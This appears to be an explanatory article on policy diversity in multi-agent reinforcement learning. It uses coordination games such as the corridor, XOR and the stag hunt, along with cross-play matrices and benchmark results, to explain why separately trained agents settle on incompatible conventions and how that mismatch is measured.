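# Policy diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning: training several policies per agent

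## What policy diversity means and what it is for

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error at the same time in a shared environment. Its uses include warehouse robots, game-playing programs, self-driving cars and automated trading. After each attempt, every agent receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise that score. Training normally starts from random behaviour, and most of these problems have more than one workable solution, so two runs of the same program on the same problem can produce different solutions. Each solution works among the agents that learned it together, but agents from different runs often perform badly together.

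Policy diversity is one way to keep the final result from depending on the outcome of a single training run. The practitioner trains several policies for each agent, from different starting points and with different partners.

### Two people in a corridor

An example that Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, use in passing is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, and each has to step aside. If both step to their own right, they end up at opposite walls and pass. If both step to their own left, that works just as well. If one steps left and the other right, they meet at the same wall and bump into each other. Give them 1 point for passing and 0 for a collision:

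| | Second walker keeps left | Second walker keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First walker keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First walker keeps right | 0 | 1 |

The philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book on conventions centres on this game, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes in the same form. Two players each choose between two options, and each gets a payoff of 1 if their choices match and nothing if they don't.

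Each walker is an agent. What an agent perceives is its observation, and what it does is its action. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A policy can involve chance, such as "keep right 70% of the time". A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent. The score depends on the joint policy, so whether "keep right" is a good policy depends on what the other walker does.

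The points are the reward. In the corridor, both walkers receive the same number of points, so they have a shared reward. In a boxing match, each side has an individual reward, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Many situations fall in between. In a task with many steps, the agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over the whole task, usually with later rewards counting for a little less.

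### How the walkers learn

Most of the work on policy diversity trains its agents with some version of the policy gradient. In words: let the agent act, see which actions led to a high return, and nudge the parameters so that those actions become more likely. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, give the standard formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)\right]$$

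Here θ stands for the parameters and J for the expected return. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after doing so. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more likely, and Q weights that direction so that actions with higher expected returns count more. E means an average over many attempts. Training repeatedly estimates the gradient of J and moves the parameters a small step in that direction to increase J.

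In the corridor, let p be the probability that the first walker keeps right and q the probability that the second does. Their expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and its slope in p is 2q − 1. Training therefore raises p if q is above one half and lowers it if q is below, and p affects q in the same way. If the walkers start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.55, both probabilities rise to 1, and if they start at 0.4 and 0.45, both fall to 0. A small chance difference in the starting probabilities determines which side the pair settles on.

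The first walker's slope depends on q, which is also changing. In the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) treat this as one of the field's core difficulties. When all agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing because it includes the other agents.

The accidental lean comes from the seed, a random number that fixes the starting weights and all the chance events of one training run. "Ten seeds" in a paper means that the same recipe was run from scratch ten times. A population is a set of policies trained for the same role or the same game. Ten seeds of the corridor would give a population of ten pairs, some that keep right and some that keep left.

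In self-play, a policy trains or is tested with copies of itself or with the partners it learned alongside. Self-play takes little compute, and the policies perform very well with those partners. But once both walkers keep right, neither meets a left-keeper again, so training doesn't prepare them for one. Strouse and colleagues call the resulting agents "brittle and stubborn collaborators".

### Equilibrium, local optimum, convention

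A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. "Both keep right" and "both keep left" are equilibria, since a walker who switches alone goes from 1 point to 0. In a third equilibrium, each walker tosses a coin to choose a side. They then pass half the time, and neither can do better by changing alone, because every choice succeeds half the time against a walker who tosses a coin.

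A local optimum is a joint policy that no small change improves, though a better one may exist. The coin toss is not a local optimum. If both walkers go right with probability 0.6, their expected reward rises from 0.50 to 0.52, so a small disturbance is enough to make training move away from the coin toss.

Now put a puddle along the walls that left-keepers use, so that passing on the left pays only 0.5. "Both keep left" is still an equilibrium and still a local optimum. The walkers would be better off keeping right, but whichever of them tries it first collides. The gradient does not help either: the first walker's slope is now 1.5q − 0.5, which is positive only if the second walker already keeps right more than a third of the time. A pair that has settled into the puddle stays in it. (With individual rewards, "better" has to refer to some particular agent, so researchers working on competitive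 games talk more of equilibria than of optima.)

Without the puddle, left and right are equally good, and the pair's habit is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate that is useful only if both partners follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) gives the example of driving on the right in the United States, and credits David Hume with the first systematic analysis of conventions. Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without ever agreeing on one. Policies trained together also form conventions without negotiating, and nothing makes separately trained pairs form the same one.

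### Alternative policies and different teammates

In this literature, "diversity" can also mean that the members of one team behave differently from each other, which causes some confusion. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) introduces a method for controlling this kind of diversity, called DiCo (Diversity Control). Each agent's policy is the sum of the outputs of two networks, one shared by the whole team and one belonging to the agent. DiCo rescales the individual networks' outputs so that the average distance between teammates' choices equals a number the practitioner has picked. In one test, four agents start in the middle of a field with four pieces of food around them, and the best strategy is to send each agent to a different piece. Agents that DiCo forced to behave identically moved as a group from one piece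 to the next.

Whether teammates should differ depends on how the reward is calculated. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) proves this for teams that divide their effort among several tasks. If a task's score is the highest effort any agent gives it, and the team earns the average score over tasks, a team of specialists earns more than a team of identical generalists. If the score is the lowest effort any agent gives it, specialising has no advantage.

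Policy diversity here means having alternative policies for the same agent. Four agents can share out four pieces of food, one each, in 24 ways. A team that has learned one of these ways has varied members but no policy diversity, while a set of teams that have learned different ways does have it. In the corridor, both walkers follow the same rule, "keep right", so the teammates don't differ, but "keep left" is a complete alternative. Bettini and colleagues make the same distinction, between agents acting together in one task and agents in a population.

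### What the extra policies are for

People train a set of policies for two reasons, and it pays to keep them apart because they call for different methods.

One purpose is to find a better solution than a single run would. In the corridor with the puddle, for example, one can train several pairs, score each and keep only the best. If one run reaches the good solution with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent runs does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1, ten runs give a 65% chance, and it takes 22 runs to reach 90%. But p can be so small that simply repeating the training is impractical. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studies the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters earn 4 each if both go for the stag and 1 each if both go for a hare. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter suffers a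 loss, from −5 to −100 in the experiments, and the other gets 3. Standard policy-gradient training rarely reached the stag, and did so less often as the loss grew. The paper's method trains policies on altered versions of the rewards and then evaluates them in the original game.

The other reason is to cope with partners or opponents who settled on a different solution. In the plain corridor, picking the best of ten pairs doesn't help, because all ten score a perfect 1. A right-keeper will still collide with a walker from another run about half the time. Real benchmarks show the same pattern. In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together, self-play policies averaged 172 points with their own partners and 36 with partners from other seeds. In another kitchen, the averages were 145 and −81. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and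 colleagues, 2026) reprints these older scores for comparison. The policies lack zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate well with a new partner without practicing together first. In competitive games, the equivalent skill is working out which equilibrium the opponent is playing and responding to it.

Discarding the rest of the set would be a mistake here, because a right-keeper can learn to deal with left-keepers only by training with them. Weak policies are also more useful than they would be in a search. A half-trained cook is useless as a final product but a fairly realistic partner, so Strouse and colleagues included half-trained copies in their training set.

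Tang and colleagues point out that an agent cannot adapt to another player in a game with a single simultaneous move, because it learns nothing about that player before it has to act. A walker that must choose a side before seeing the other move will pass successfully only half the time against an even mixture of left-keepers and right-keepers, however many of them it has trained with. To do better, it needs to see the other's first step or meet the same walker again.

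Greater differences between the policies do not necessarily prepare an agent better. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in Overcooked on the most behaviourally varied population they could generate, and found that it coordinated worse with partners it had not trained with.

### Where the idea came from

Sets of policies entered deep reinforcement learning mainly through competition. In 2017 Lowe and colleagues gave each agent several sub-policies and drew one at random for every episode. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents trained side by side overfit to each other. It proposed a pool that grows by one policy per player in each round, with each new policy trained to do well against a mixture of the opponents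 already in the pool. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers trained against random older versions of their opponents. When they trained against only the newest version, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. From about 2020 attention moved to cooperation with unfamiliar partners, including people, and Strouse and colleagues' Fictitious Co-Play, which trains one agent with a frozen set of self-play partners, became a standard baseline. By 2023 researchers were using language models to write robot control policies as program code, and *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to produce a whole population of partners.

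### The decisions in order

A sensible first step is to check whether there is a problem by training a few seeds, swapping partners between them, and measuring how far the score drops. This test is called cross-play. A large drop means that the runs have formed incompatible conventions. A small drop does not mean that the policies are good. In the stag hunt, for example, nearly every run learns to hunt the hare, so the policies are compatible but all of them are poor.

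The next decision is how many runs to include in the set, and whether to save copies from partway through training (checkpoints) as well as the finished policies. Which policies train together matters as much as the number of runs. If all the policies in a shared-reward game train together, they tend to converge on one way of playing, and the set is not much more varied than a single self-play run.

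Chance differences between seeds may not make the policies diverse enough. The practitioner then has to push them apart, for example by altering the reward, adding a bonus for unusual behaviour, or training each new policy to fail at cooperating with the existing ones. All of these methods depend on a definition of "different", which is hard to get right. Teiletche and colleagues give the example of two cooks who take different routes through the kitchen but both only carry onions. A measure based on routes counts them as diverse, although they are effectively the same to a partner.

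A finished set of policies has three uses. The policies can stay separate as candidates, so that someone can select one later. They can act as an ensemble, by drawing one at random, averaging or voting. Or they can serve as training partners for one adaptive policy, which learns the best response to the whole set and adjusts to whichever partner it is paired with. Any claim that this policy works with unfamiliar partners needs a test with held-out partners, which took no part in training.

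The computing time needed to train the policies grows in proportion to their number, and the time needed to test them against each other grows faster. A set of 32, the size Strouse and colleagues used, contains 496 different pairs.

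## Why separate training runs settle on different solutions

In the corridor, a small difference in starting habits decides which side two walkers end up on. Researchers often study this effect in the XOR game, which also has two equally good solutions and which some common training methods cannot solve.

### The XOR game, step by step

In the XOR game, two agents choose between actions A and B at the same moment, without communicating. Both get 1 point if their choices differ and nothing if they match. XOR is short for "exclusive or", a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Two robots at a narrow doorway face a similar problem, because one has to go while the other waits, and it doesn't matter which.

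Let p be the chance that agent 1 chooses A, and q the chance that agent 2 does. The expected reward is

$$J(p,q) = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

Its slope is 1 − 2q in p and 1 − 2p in q, which are the corridor's slopes with the signs reversed. Training therefore makes each agent more likely to choose A if its partner chooses A less than half the time.

Suppose a run starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.3. The slopes are 0.4 and −0.2, so p rises and q falls. If each update moves the two chances by a tenth of their slopes, and any value that overshoots 0 or 1 stops there, the run takes seven updates:

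| Update | p | q | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A run that starts at (0.3, 0.6) goes through the same numbers with p and q exchanged, and ends at (0, 1).

The sign of p − q at the start decides the outcome. The difference between the two slopes is (1 − 2q) − (1 − 2p) = 2(p − q), so the gap between the two chances grows in proportion to its own size and never changes sign. From (0.9, 0.7), for example, both chances fall at first because both agents choose A too often, but q starts out falling twice as fast as p, and the run still ends at (1, 0). Because the growth is exponential, a gap of 0.01 takes only about four times as long to reach 1 as a gap of 0.3. If p and q are exactly equal, both move towards 0.5, the coin toss, until noise in training makes them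 unequal.

Both finished runs earn the maximum reward of 1. In the run that ended at (1, 0), agent 1 always plays A and agent 2 always plays B. In the run that ended at (0, 1), agent 1 always plays B and agent 2 always plays A. If agent 1 from the (1, 0) run is paired with agent 2 from the (0, 1) run, both play A and the reward is 0. In the other cross-pairing, both play B and the reward is also 0.

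### One network for both agents, or one each

Many cooperative systems train a single network and use it for every agent, which saves computing time and pools the agents' experience. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves that a shared policy cannot solve the XOR game. Both good solutions require p and q to differ, but a shared policy keeps them equal, so the expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.5. The paper also proves that policy gradient can reach a perfect solution when each agent has its own policy, and notes that the initial policies largely determine which one it reaches.

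The two walkers in the corridor can share a network without harm because they follow the same rule, but separate training runs can still settle on different sides.

One compromise that adds little computation is to keep a single network but include the agent's number in its input, so that the same weights can produce different behaviour for agent 1 and agent 2. Fu and colleagues tested this in Bridge, a version of the XOR game that unfolds over time. Two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge too narrow for both, and one must step aside while the other crosses. At every step, each agent loses points in proportion to its distance from its goal. Averaged over three seeds, the shared network with agent numbers and the separate networks both reached the best possible score of −0.48, while the shared network without numbers scored −0.64.

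On one map of a StarCraft combat benchmark, with five units against six, a shared network that received each agent's identity as input won 89% of games, a plain shared network won 35%, and separate networks won 44%. Separate networks did worst on maps with many units, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the larger number of parameters. They recommend always including the agent's identity in the input and trying separate networks only when there are few agents.

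A training run with separate policies can settle on one solution even when others are equally good. In a four-agent extension of the XOR game, each agent has four actions and the team scores only if all four agents choose differently, which happens in 24 of the 256 possible combinations. Separate policies always converged on only one of the 24. Fu and colleagues got one joint policy to cover all 24 by having the agents choose in sequence, with each agent told what the earlier ones had picked, which they call an autoregressive policy. This requires the agents to communicate every action as they act, and it slows training.

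### The stag hunt: when one solution is worse

The solutions to the XOR game all score the same, but in the stag hunt one solution scores higher than the other, and the odds that a run finds the better one can be calculated.

In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, hunting the stag together pays a = 4, taking the hare while the partner hunts the stag pays b = 3, hunting the stag alone brings a loss c, and two hare hunters get d = 1 each. Their Theorem 1 uses the ratio

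$$\varepsilon = \frac{a-b}{d-c}$$

which compares what a hunter gains by joining a partner at the stag with what it loses by going there alone. If ε lies between 0 and 1, and each hunter's initial probability of hunting the stag is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, then policy gradient reaches the stag equilibrium with probability at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1+2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}$$

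For c = −5, ε is 1/6 and the bound is about 27%. For c = −100 it is about 2%.

Whether hunting the stag is the better choice depends on how often the partner hunts it too. If the partner does so with probability y, hunting the stag earns 4y + c(1 − y) points on average, and hunting the hare earns 3y + (1 − y). At c = −5, the stag earns more only if y is above 6/7, or about 86%. Even with a partner who hunts the stag 80% of the time, the hare earns more, 2.6 points to 2.2. At c = −100, y must be above 99%.

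If both hunters start below the threshold, training lowers both probabilities of hunting the stag, and the pair ends up with hares. At c = −5 this happens with probability (6/7)², or 73%. The remaining 27% is Tang and colleagues' upper bound on the chance of reaching the stag. The bound is loose because it counts every run in which at least one hunter starts above the threshold, and most of those fail as well. If x and y are the two hunters' probabilities, the slopes are 7y − 6 for x and 7x − 6 for y, which sum to 7(x + y) − 12. If training follows the gradient exactly, the pair reaches the stag only when x + y starts above 12/7, which happens in 2 out of 49 runs, or about 4%.

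| Loss for a lone stag hunter (c) | Partner must hunt the stag more often than | Upper bound from Theorem 1 | Chance with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 85.7% | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 98.1% | 3.8% | 0.074% |
| −100 | 99.0% | 2.0% | 0.019% |

The last column shows why repeating the training soon becomes impractical. Real training is noisy and uses neural networks, so its success rates will differ from these, but a larger loss still shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the stag.

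The basin of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which training converges to it. Policy gradient has been proven to converge if it starts near enough to a stable equilibrium, but the proofs don't cover which equilibrium a run will start near. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and maps the basins of a stag hunt by training from a grid of 441 starting points. Just over a quarter of the starts led to cooperation.

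### A target that moves

As in the corridor, each hunter's slope depends on a partner who is also learning. Take two hunters at c = −5 who start with probabilities 0.9 and 0.75 of going for the stag. The first hunter's probability is above the 6/7 threshold, so training makes the second hunter more likely to go for the stag. The second hunter's is below it, so training makes the first hunter less likely to. With updates of a twentieth of the slope, the first hunter drops to 0.83 after two updates, which is below the threshold. Learning to hunt the stag was right for the second hunter given its partner at the time, but now its probability starts to fall too, and both end up with hares.

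Lowe and colleagues point out that an agent's stored experience also goes out of date as its partners learn, because the result of an action depends on what the partners were doing at the time.

Shcherbinin and colleagues added a term to each agent's update that estimates how its present behaviour will affect the partner's next updates. In their stag hunt, this raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%. The added starting points lay along the boundary between the two basins, where a small change in direction is enough to send a run into the other basin. A control that took larger steps without the extra term did not help.

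### How an accident becomes a convention

Early in training, when the policies are nearly random, each update is based on a limited sample of attempts and can point in the wrong direction. This problem grows with the number of agents. For a simple setting where every agent starts with even odds between two actions, Lowe and colleagues calculated that the probability of a single sampled attempt giving an update in the right direction is proportional to 0.5^N, where N is the number of agents.

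In the XOR game, the agents' first preferences can come from just a few attempts in which agent 1 happened to play A and agent 2 happened to play B. Those attempts scored, so the update makes both choices more likely, which produces more attempts of the same kind. As each agent favors its action more, the other gains more by favoring its own. By the time p is near 1 and q is near 0, agent 1 would lose by playing B and rarely tries it. More training only strengthens this convention.

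Tang and colleagues describe an accident of this kind in a simplified two-player version of the online game Agar.io. Each player controls a cell that grows by eating smaller cells. Two learning agents can corner prey together, but they have to stay close, which lets the larger one eat the smaller. The agents first learned to hunt and sometimes cooperated. Then one accidentally attacked the other and received a large immediate reward. Training made the attacks more frequent, and the agents eventually kept apart and hunted alone.

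Conventions can form quickly in larger games too. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), agents trained with MAPPO, a standard policy-gradient method, in a small Overcooked kitchen for 92,160 steps, which is short by the standards of the field. They scored 18.49 with the team they had trained in and 2.99 with ten held-out partners.

### What the small games leave out

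Repeating a game isn't enough by itself to make agents coordinate, though it should help, since each agent can respond to what its partner did earlier. Tang and colleagues also had their hunters play ten rounds at c = −50, with each hunter able to observe what both had done in the previous round. Ordinary training still ended with a combined score of 20, which is what two hunters earn by taking the hare in every round. Hunting the stag together every round would have earned them 80.

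The small games also give agents nothing to observe. In most real tasks each agent sees only part of the situation, and the meaning of one agent's action to another can itself be a convention. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two players. Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and can turn a signal on or off. Bob sees only the signal and guesses the pet, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if wrong. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, and a pair that agrees on either scores 10. If Alice uses one code and Bob the other, they score −10. Alice can also give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, which scores 7 with any partner who guesses the pet he sees.

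Neural networks are the third omission. In a small game, p can change without affecting anything else. In a network, one set of weights produces the behaviour in every situation, so an update made for one situation also changes behaviour in others. The clear gains that Shcherbinin and colleagues found in the stag hunt did not carry over when they tried their methods with networks in an Overcooked kitchen where a counter separates the cooks, so that neither can make soup alone. They trained 25 seeds of each method, and every method had a median score of zero. With the ordinary method, four seeds learned something, scoring between 3 and 34.5. With the version that kept only the term for the partner's learning, one seed reached 117 and the rest stayed at or near zero.

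### Runs that settle on the same solution

How much separate runs disagree depends partly on the entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably that most policy-gradient methods include to keep agents exploring. Forkel and colleagues proved that, if the bonus is large enough, training ends at the same joint policy from every starting point. The proof applies to policies stored as tables, with one entry per situation, and trained with exact gradients.

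In the XOR game, the threshold is a bonus weight of 0.5. Above it, every run ends at the coin toss, so policies from different runs can be paired without losing reward. But the agents no longer coordinate, and their expected reward is only 0.5. A large bonus is useful only where agents can play well without making an arbitrary choice.

Hanabi seems to be such a game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. Forkel and colleagues trained two-player teams with a bonus weight of 0.01 and then had each policy always take its most likely action. The teams scored 24.51 out of 25 with their own partners, but 15.45 with partners from other seeds. At a weight of 0.05, the scores were 24.48 and 24.45. Networks with no memory beyond their latest observation needed a much larger bonus before their seeds became compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest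 that such networks have to fit their communication into highly specialised conventions.

A bonus large enough to make separate training runs compatible can also keep agents from learning well. In the pet game, a large enough bonus led separately trained pairs to choose the reliable option, showing Bob the pet. But when Forkel and colleagues raised the penalty for showing it from 3 to 8, Alice learned to quit for 1 point, although the best reliable return was 2. Under so large a bonus, Bob didn't guess correctly often enough to make showing the pet worthwhile. In another benchmark, Yokai, policies from different seeds became compatible only at bonuses so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

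Some tasks may leave little room for separate runs to settle on different conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested driving agents trained by self-play, with five seeds for each of the selected settings. When driving together, agents from different seeds reached their goals about as often as agents from the same seed, and drove about as realistically. Perhaps the street layout already determines most of what the agents would otherwise need a convention for.

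### The same mismatch in recorded data

The mismatch can also arise within one training run if the agents learn from a fixed set of recordings instead of from their own attempts. Developers use this approach, called offline learning, where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in driving or running a power grid. The recordings often come from several sources, so they can contain several conventions.

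Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Policy Agreement*, use the term policy mismatch for a combination of actions that is not a best combination, even though each action belongs to one. Suppose the recordings of the XOR game contain "A, B" and "B, A" equally often. Each agent, learning separately, finds A and B equally good and picks each with probability one half. The two agents then choose the same action, and so mismatch, 50% of the time. The problem remains even when the recordings include all four combinations with their correct scores.

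Agents that learn from their own attempts avoid this problem because their data change as they learn. Once the pair leans towards "A, B", most new attempts are "A, B", and the data become consistent. Recorded data don't change. Suppose both agents chose A in 60% of the recorded attempts. B is then each agent's best response to its recorded partner, so if both learn that response, they both play B and score 0. In live training, agent 2's slope would have reversed in favour of A as soon as agent 1 chose A less than half the time. The partner's changing behaviour makes live learning unpredictable, but it also allows the agents to coordinate. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues) uses simple two-player games to analyse failures of methods that respond to recorded partners.

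Zhou and colleagues compared several offline methods on the XOR game, using five seeds for each. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded data, averaged 0.80 when the data contained only the two good combinations, 0.00 when they also contained "A, A", and 0.40 when they contained all four. Better data did not reliably raise scores. In one communication task, cloning scored 2.25 on the poor data set and 1.61 on the good one.

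The new method first trains agents to choose actions in sequence, as in the autoregressive approach, then trains separate policies to reproduce the joint choices without communicating. Before acting, the agents agree on a random number, for example by using the same seed, and each feeds it to its own copy of a network that selects a joint action. The same number gives every agent the same joint action, and a new number can give a different one. The new method and an earlier one, AlberDICE, both scored a perfect 1 on all three XOR data sets, but in the communication task the new method scored 73 to 75 and AlberDICE 48 to 49.

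The agreement works only if the agents have the same information. Zhou and colleagues assume that every agent sees the full environment state. When agents see different parts of it, they can choose different joint actions from the same random number, so they may have to exchange observations first.

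## How to measure the mismatch between separately trained policies

Cross-play, which pairs policies from different training runs, is the usual test of whether the runs have settled on different solutions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced zero-shot coordination as a research problem and used cross-play to measure it.

### The procedure

For a game with two seats, such as the left and right robots at a narrow doorway, the test goes as follows.

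1. Train the same program S times, changing only the seed. Each run produces one policy for each seat.
2. Measure every run's self-play score and discard the runs that never learned the task. Fix the cut-off before looking at any cross-play scores.
3. Pair the first-seat policy of every run with the second-seat policy of every run, including its own, and let each pair play a few hundred games or more. Write the average scores into a table with S rows and S columns, the cross-play matrix.
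4. Average the diagonal cells, where both policies come from the same run, then average all the other cells and subtract.

Let J(π¹ᵢ, π²ⱼ) be the average score when run i supplies the first seat and run j the second. The two averages, as Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define them, come to

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(\pi_i^1,\pi_i^2) \qquad\qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)$$

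and the self-play–cross-play gap is the first minus the second. Any two runs fill two cells of the matrix, one for each seat order, because run 1's left robot with run 2's right robot is a different team from run 2's left robot with run 1's right robot.

In games with more than two players, each seat goes to a policy from a different run, and the gap between self-play and cross-play scores can grow quickly as players are added. The Hanabi teams that Forkel and colleagues trained with a small entropy bonus lost about 9 points in cross-play with two players. With three players, the score fell from 24.76 in self-play to 3.57 in cross-play, and with four it fell from 24.59 to 0.31, so the self-play scores alone would not have revealed the drop.

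### Reading the matrix

Suppose five runs each train two robots to share a doorway, and each pairing gets a score from 0 to 10 for how often both robots get through. In runs 1 to 3 the left robot has learned to go first, and in runs 4 and 5 the right robot has. The (invented) matrix might look like this:

| | Right robot from run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left robot from run 1** | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
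| **Run 2** | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| **Run 3** | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Run 4** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| **Run 5** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The diagonal averages 9.6 and the other twenty cells average 4.6, a gap of 5.0, but no pairing scores close to 4.6. Robots from different runs average 8.75 if they use the same convention, which is nearly as good as self-play, and 1.8 if their conventions differ.

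The low scores form two blocks with different causes. In the top-right block, both robots go and collide. In the bottom-left block, both wait until one happens to move, which works a little more often. A tester who tried only one seat order would have missed one of these failures.

Run numbers are arbitrary, so the blocks appear only when the rows and columns are ordered to put compatible runs next to each other. A run that failed to learn has low scores across its whole row and column, including the diagonal cell. If all the off-diagonal cells are low, each run may have its own convention, or the policies may be breaking down in unfamiliar situations.

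The gap should also be reported with the cross-play score. In the pet game, pairs that rely on a code score 10 in self-play but average 0 in cross-play when the population is large. Pairs in which Alice shows Bob the pet score 7 in both. A gap of zero can also mean that the policies fail in both settings. In a 16-card version of the cooperative card game Yokai, Chirra and colleagues report that a standard policy-gradient method scored 0.0 in both self-play and cross-play.

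### Joint policy correlation, the early form of the test

Three years before the Other-Play paper, Lanctot and colleagues built the same kind of matrix and named the effect joint policy correlation. They ran each experiment several times with different seeds, paired every player 1 with every player 2 for 100 episodes, and entered the two players' combined reward in each cell. Their measure is the share of the reward that a change of partner destroys:

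$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D}-\bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

Lanctot and colleagues put the average returns of all policy pairings in a matrix, with policies trained together on the diagonal and policies from separate runs in the other cells. They measured the loss as (D̄ − Ō)/D̄, where D̄ is the mean of the diagonal and Ō is the mean of the other cells. In their laser tag game, two players move around a grid, see only part of it, and score by hitting each other with a light beam. On the smallest map, D̄ was 30.44 and Ō was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two larger maps, where the players saw a smaller share of the grid, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. The loss was 0.3% in a game of collecting apples and 2.2% in one where both players had to reach a destination. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these two games required no coordination.

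Laser tag is not cooperative, so a fall in the combined reward means that the policies' results depended on the particular opponent they had learned with, not that a team has stopped working.

The measure is a proportion, so it allows comparisons between games with different scoring. For the doorway matrix it is 52%. It fails when scores can be negative, as in some newer benchmarks. For example, a fall from 145 to −81 would count as a 156% loss.

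### Gaps on current benchmarks

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) redesigned the Overcooked kitchens so that often only one cook can see which dish to make, and wrong dishes can cost points. They trained ten seeds of plain self-play on each of six new layouts. Self-play averages ranged from 145 to 195 points, but no average in cross-play, which pairs cooks from different seeds, was above 40. On a layout where a cook can reveal the recipe only through the ingredients it puts in the pot, the average fell from 172 in self-play to 36 in cross-play. On another, where the cooks get feedback only after each delivery, it fell from 145 to −81. Recordings of the games showed self-play cooks using signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Unfamiliar partners didn't know these signals, and the cooks either stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

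Yokai, which Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *The Yokai Learning Environment*, turned into a benchmark, has a similar gap. With nine cards and perfect memory of what they had seen, policies from 12 seeds averaged 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games in a harder setting with imperfect memory. (Policies that language models write as program code now do far better in cross-play on both benchmarks.)

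The driving policies in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, by contrast, showed almost no mismatch in success rate. Across dozens of saved checkpoints from three city-to-city transfers, the success rates in self-play and cross-play differed by at most half a percentage point. At the most successful checkpoint for the transfer from Boston to Singapore, both were 94.3%.

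However, every seed started from the same policy, which had learned by imitating human drivers in the first city, and a penalty discouraged it from drifting far from that policy. The paper attributes the compatibility to this shared starting point. The test scenes were also sparse, with a median of three vehicles each, so the cars may have had little to coordinate.

### Unfamiliar situations

A low cross-play score can result from clashing conventions, or from the partner leading the agent into a state (the complete situation at one moment, such as who stands where and what is in each pot) that never came up in training. A neural network's output in such a state can be almost anything.

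Gessler and colleagues isolate this effect in the Button Game, a variant of the pet game in which Alice presses one of several buttons instead of turning a single signal on or off. Each button controls two light bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the pet determines which one lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the pet. For example, button 3 might light bulb 5 for a cat and bulb 6 for a dog. Whichever button Alice presses, an odd bulb means a cat and an even bulb means a dog, so Bob has one rule that works with any policy Alice uses.

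Ten pairs of agents, each an Alice and a Bob trained together in self-play, succeeded with their own partners and failed with others. No two pairs disagreed about what a bulb meant, but each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had learned the meaning of only the bulbs those buttons lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random saw every bulb, and got a perfect score with all ten self-play Alices.

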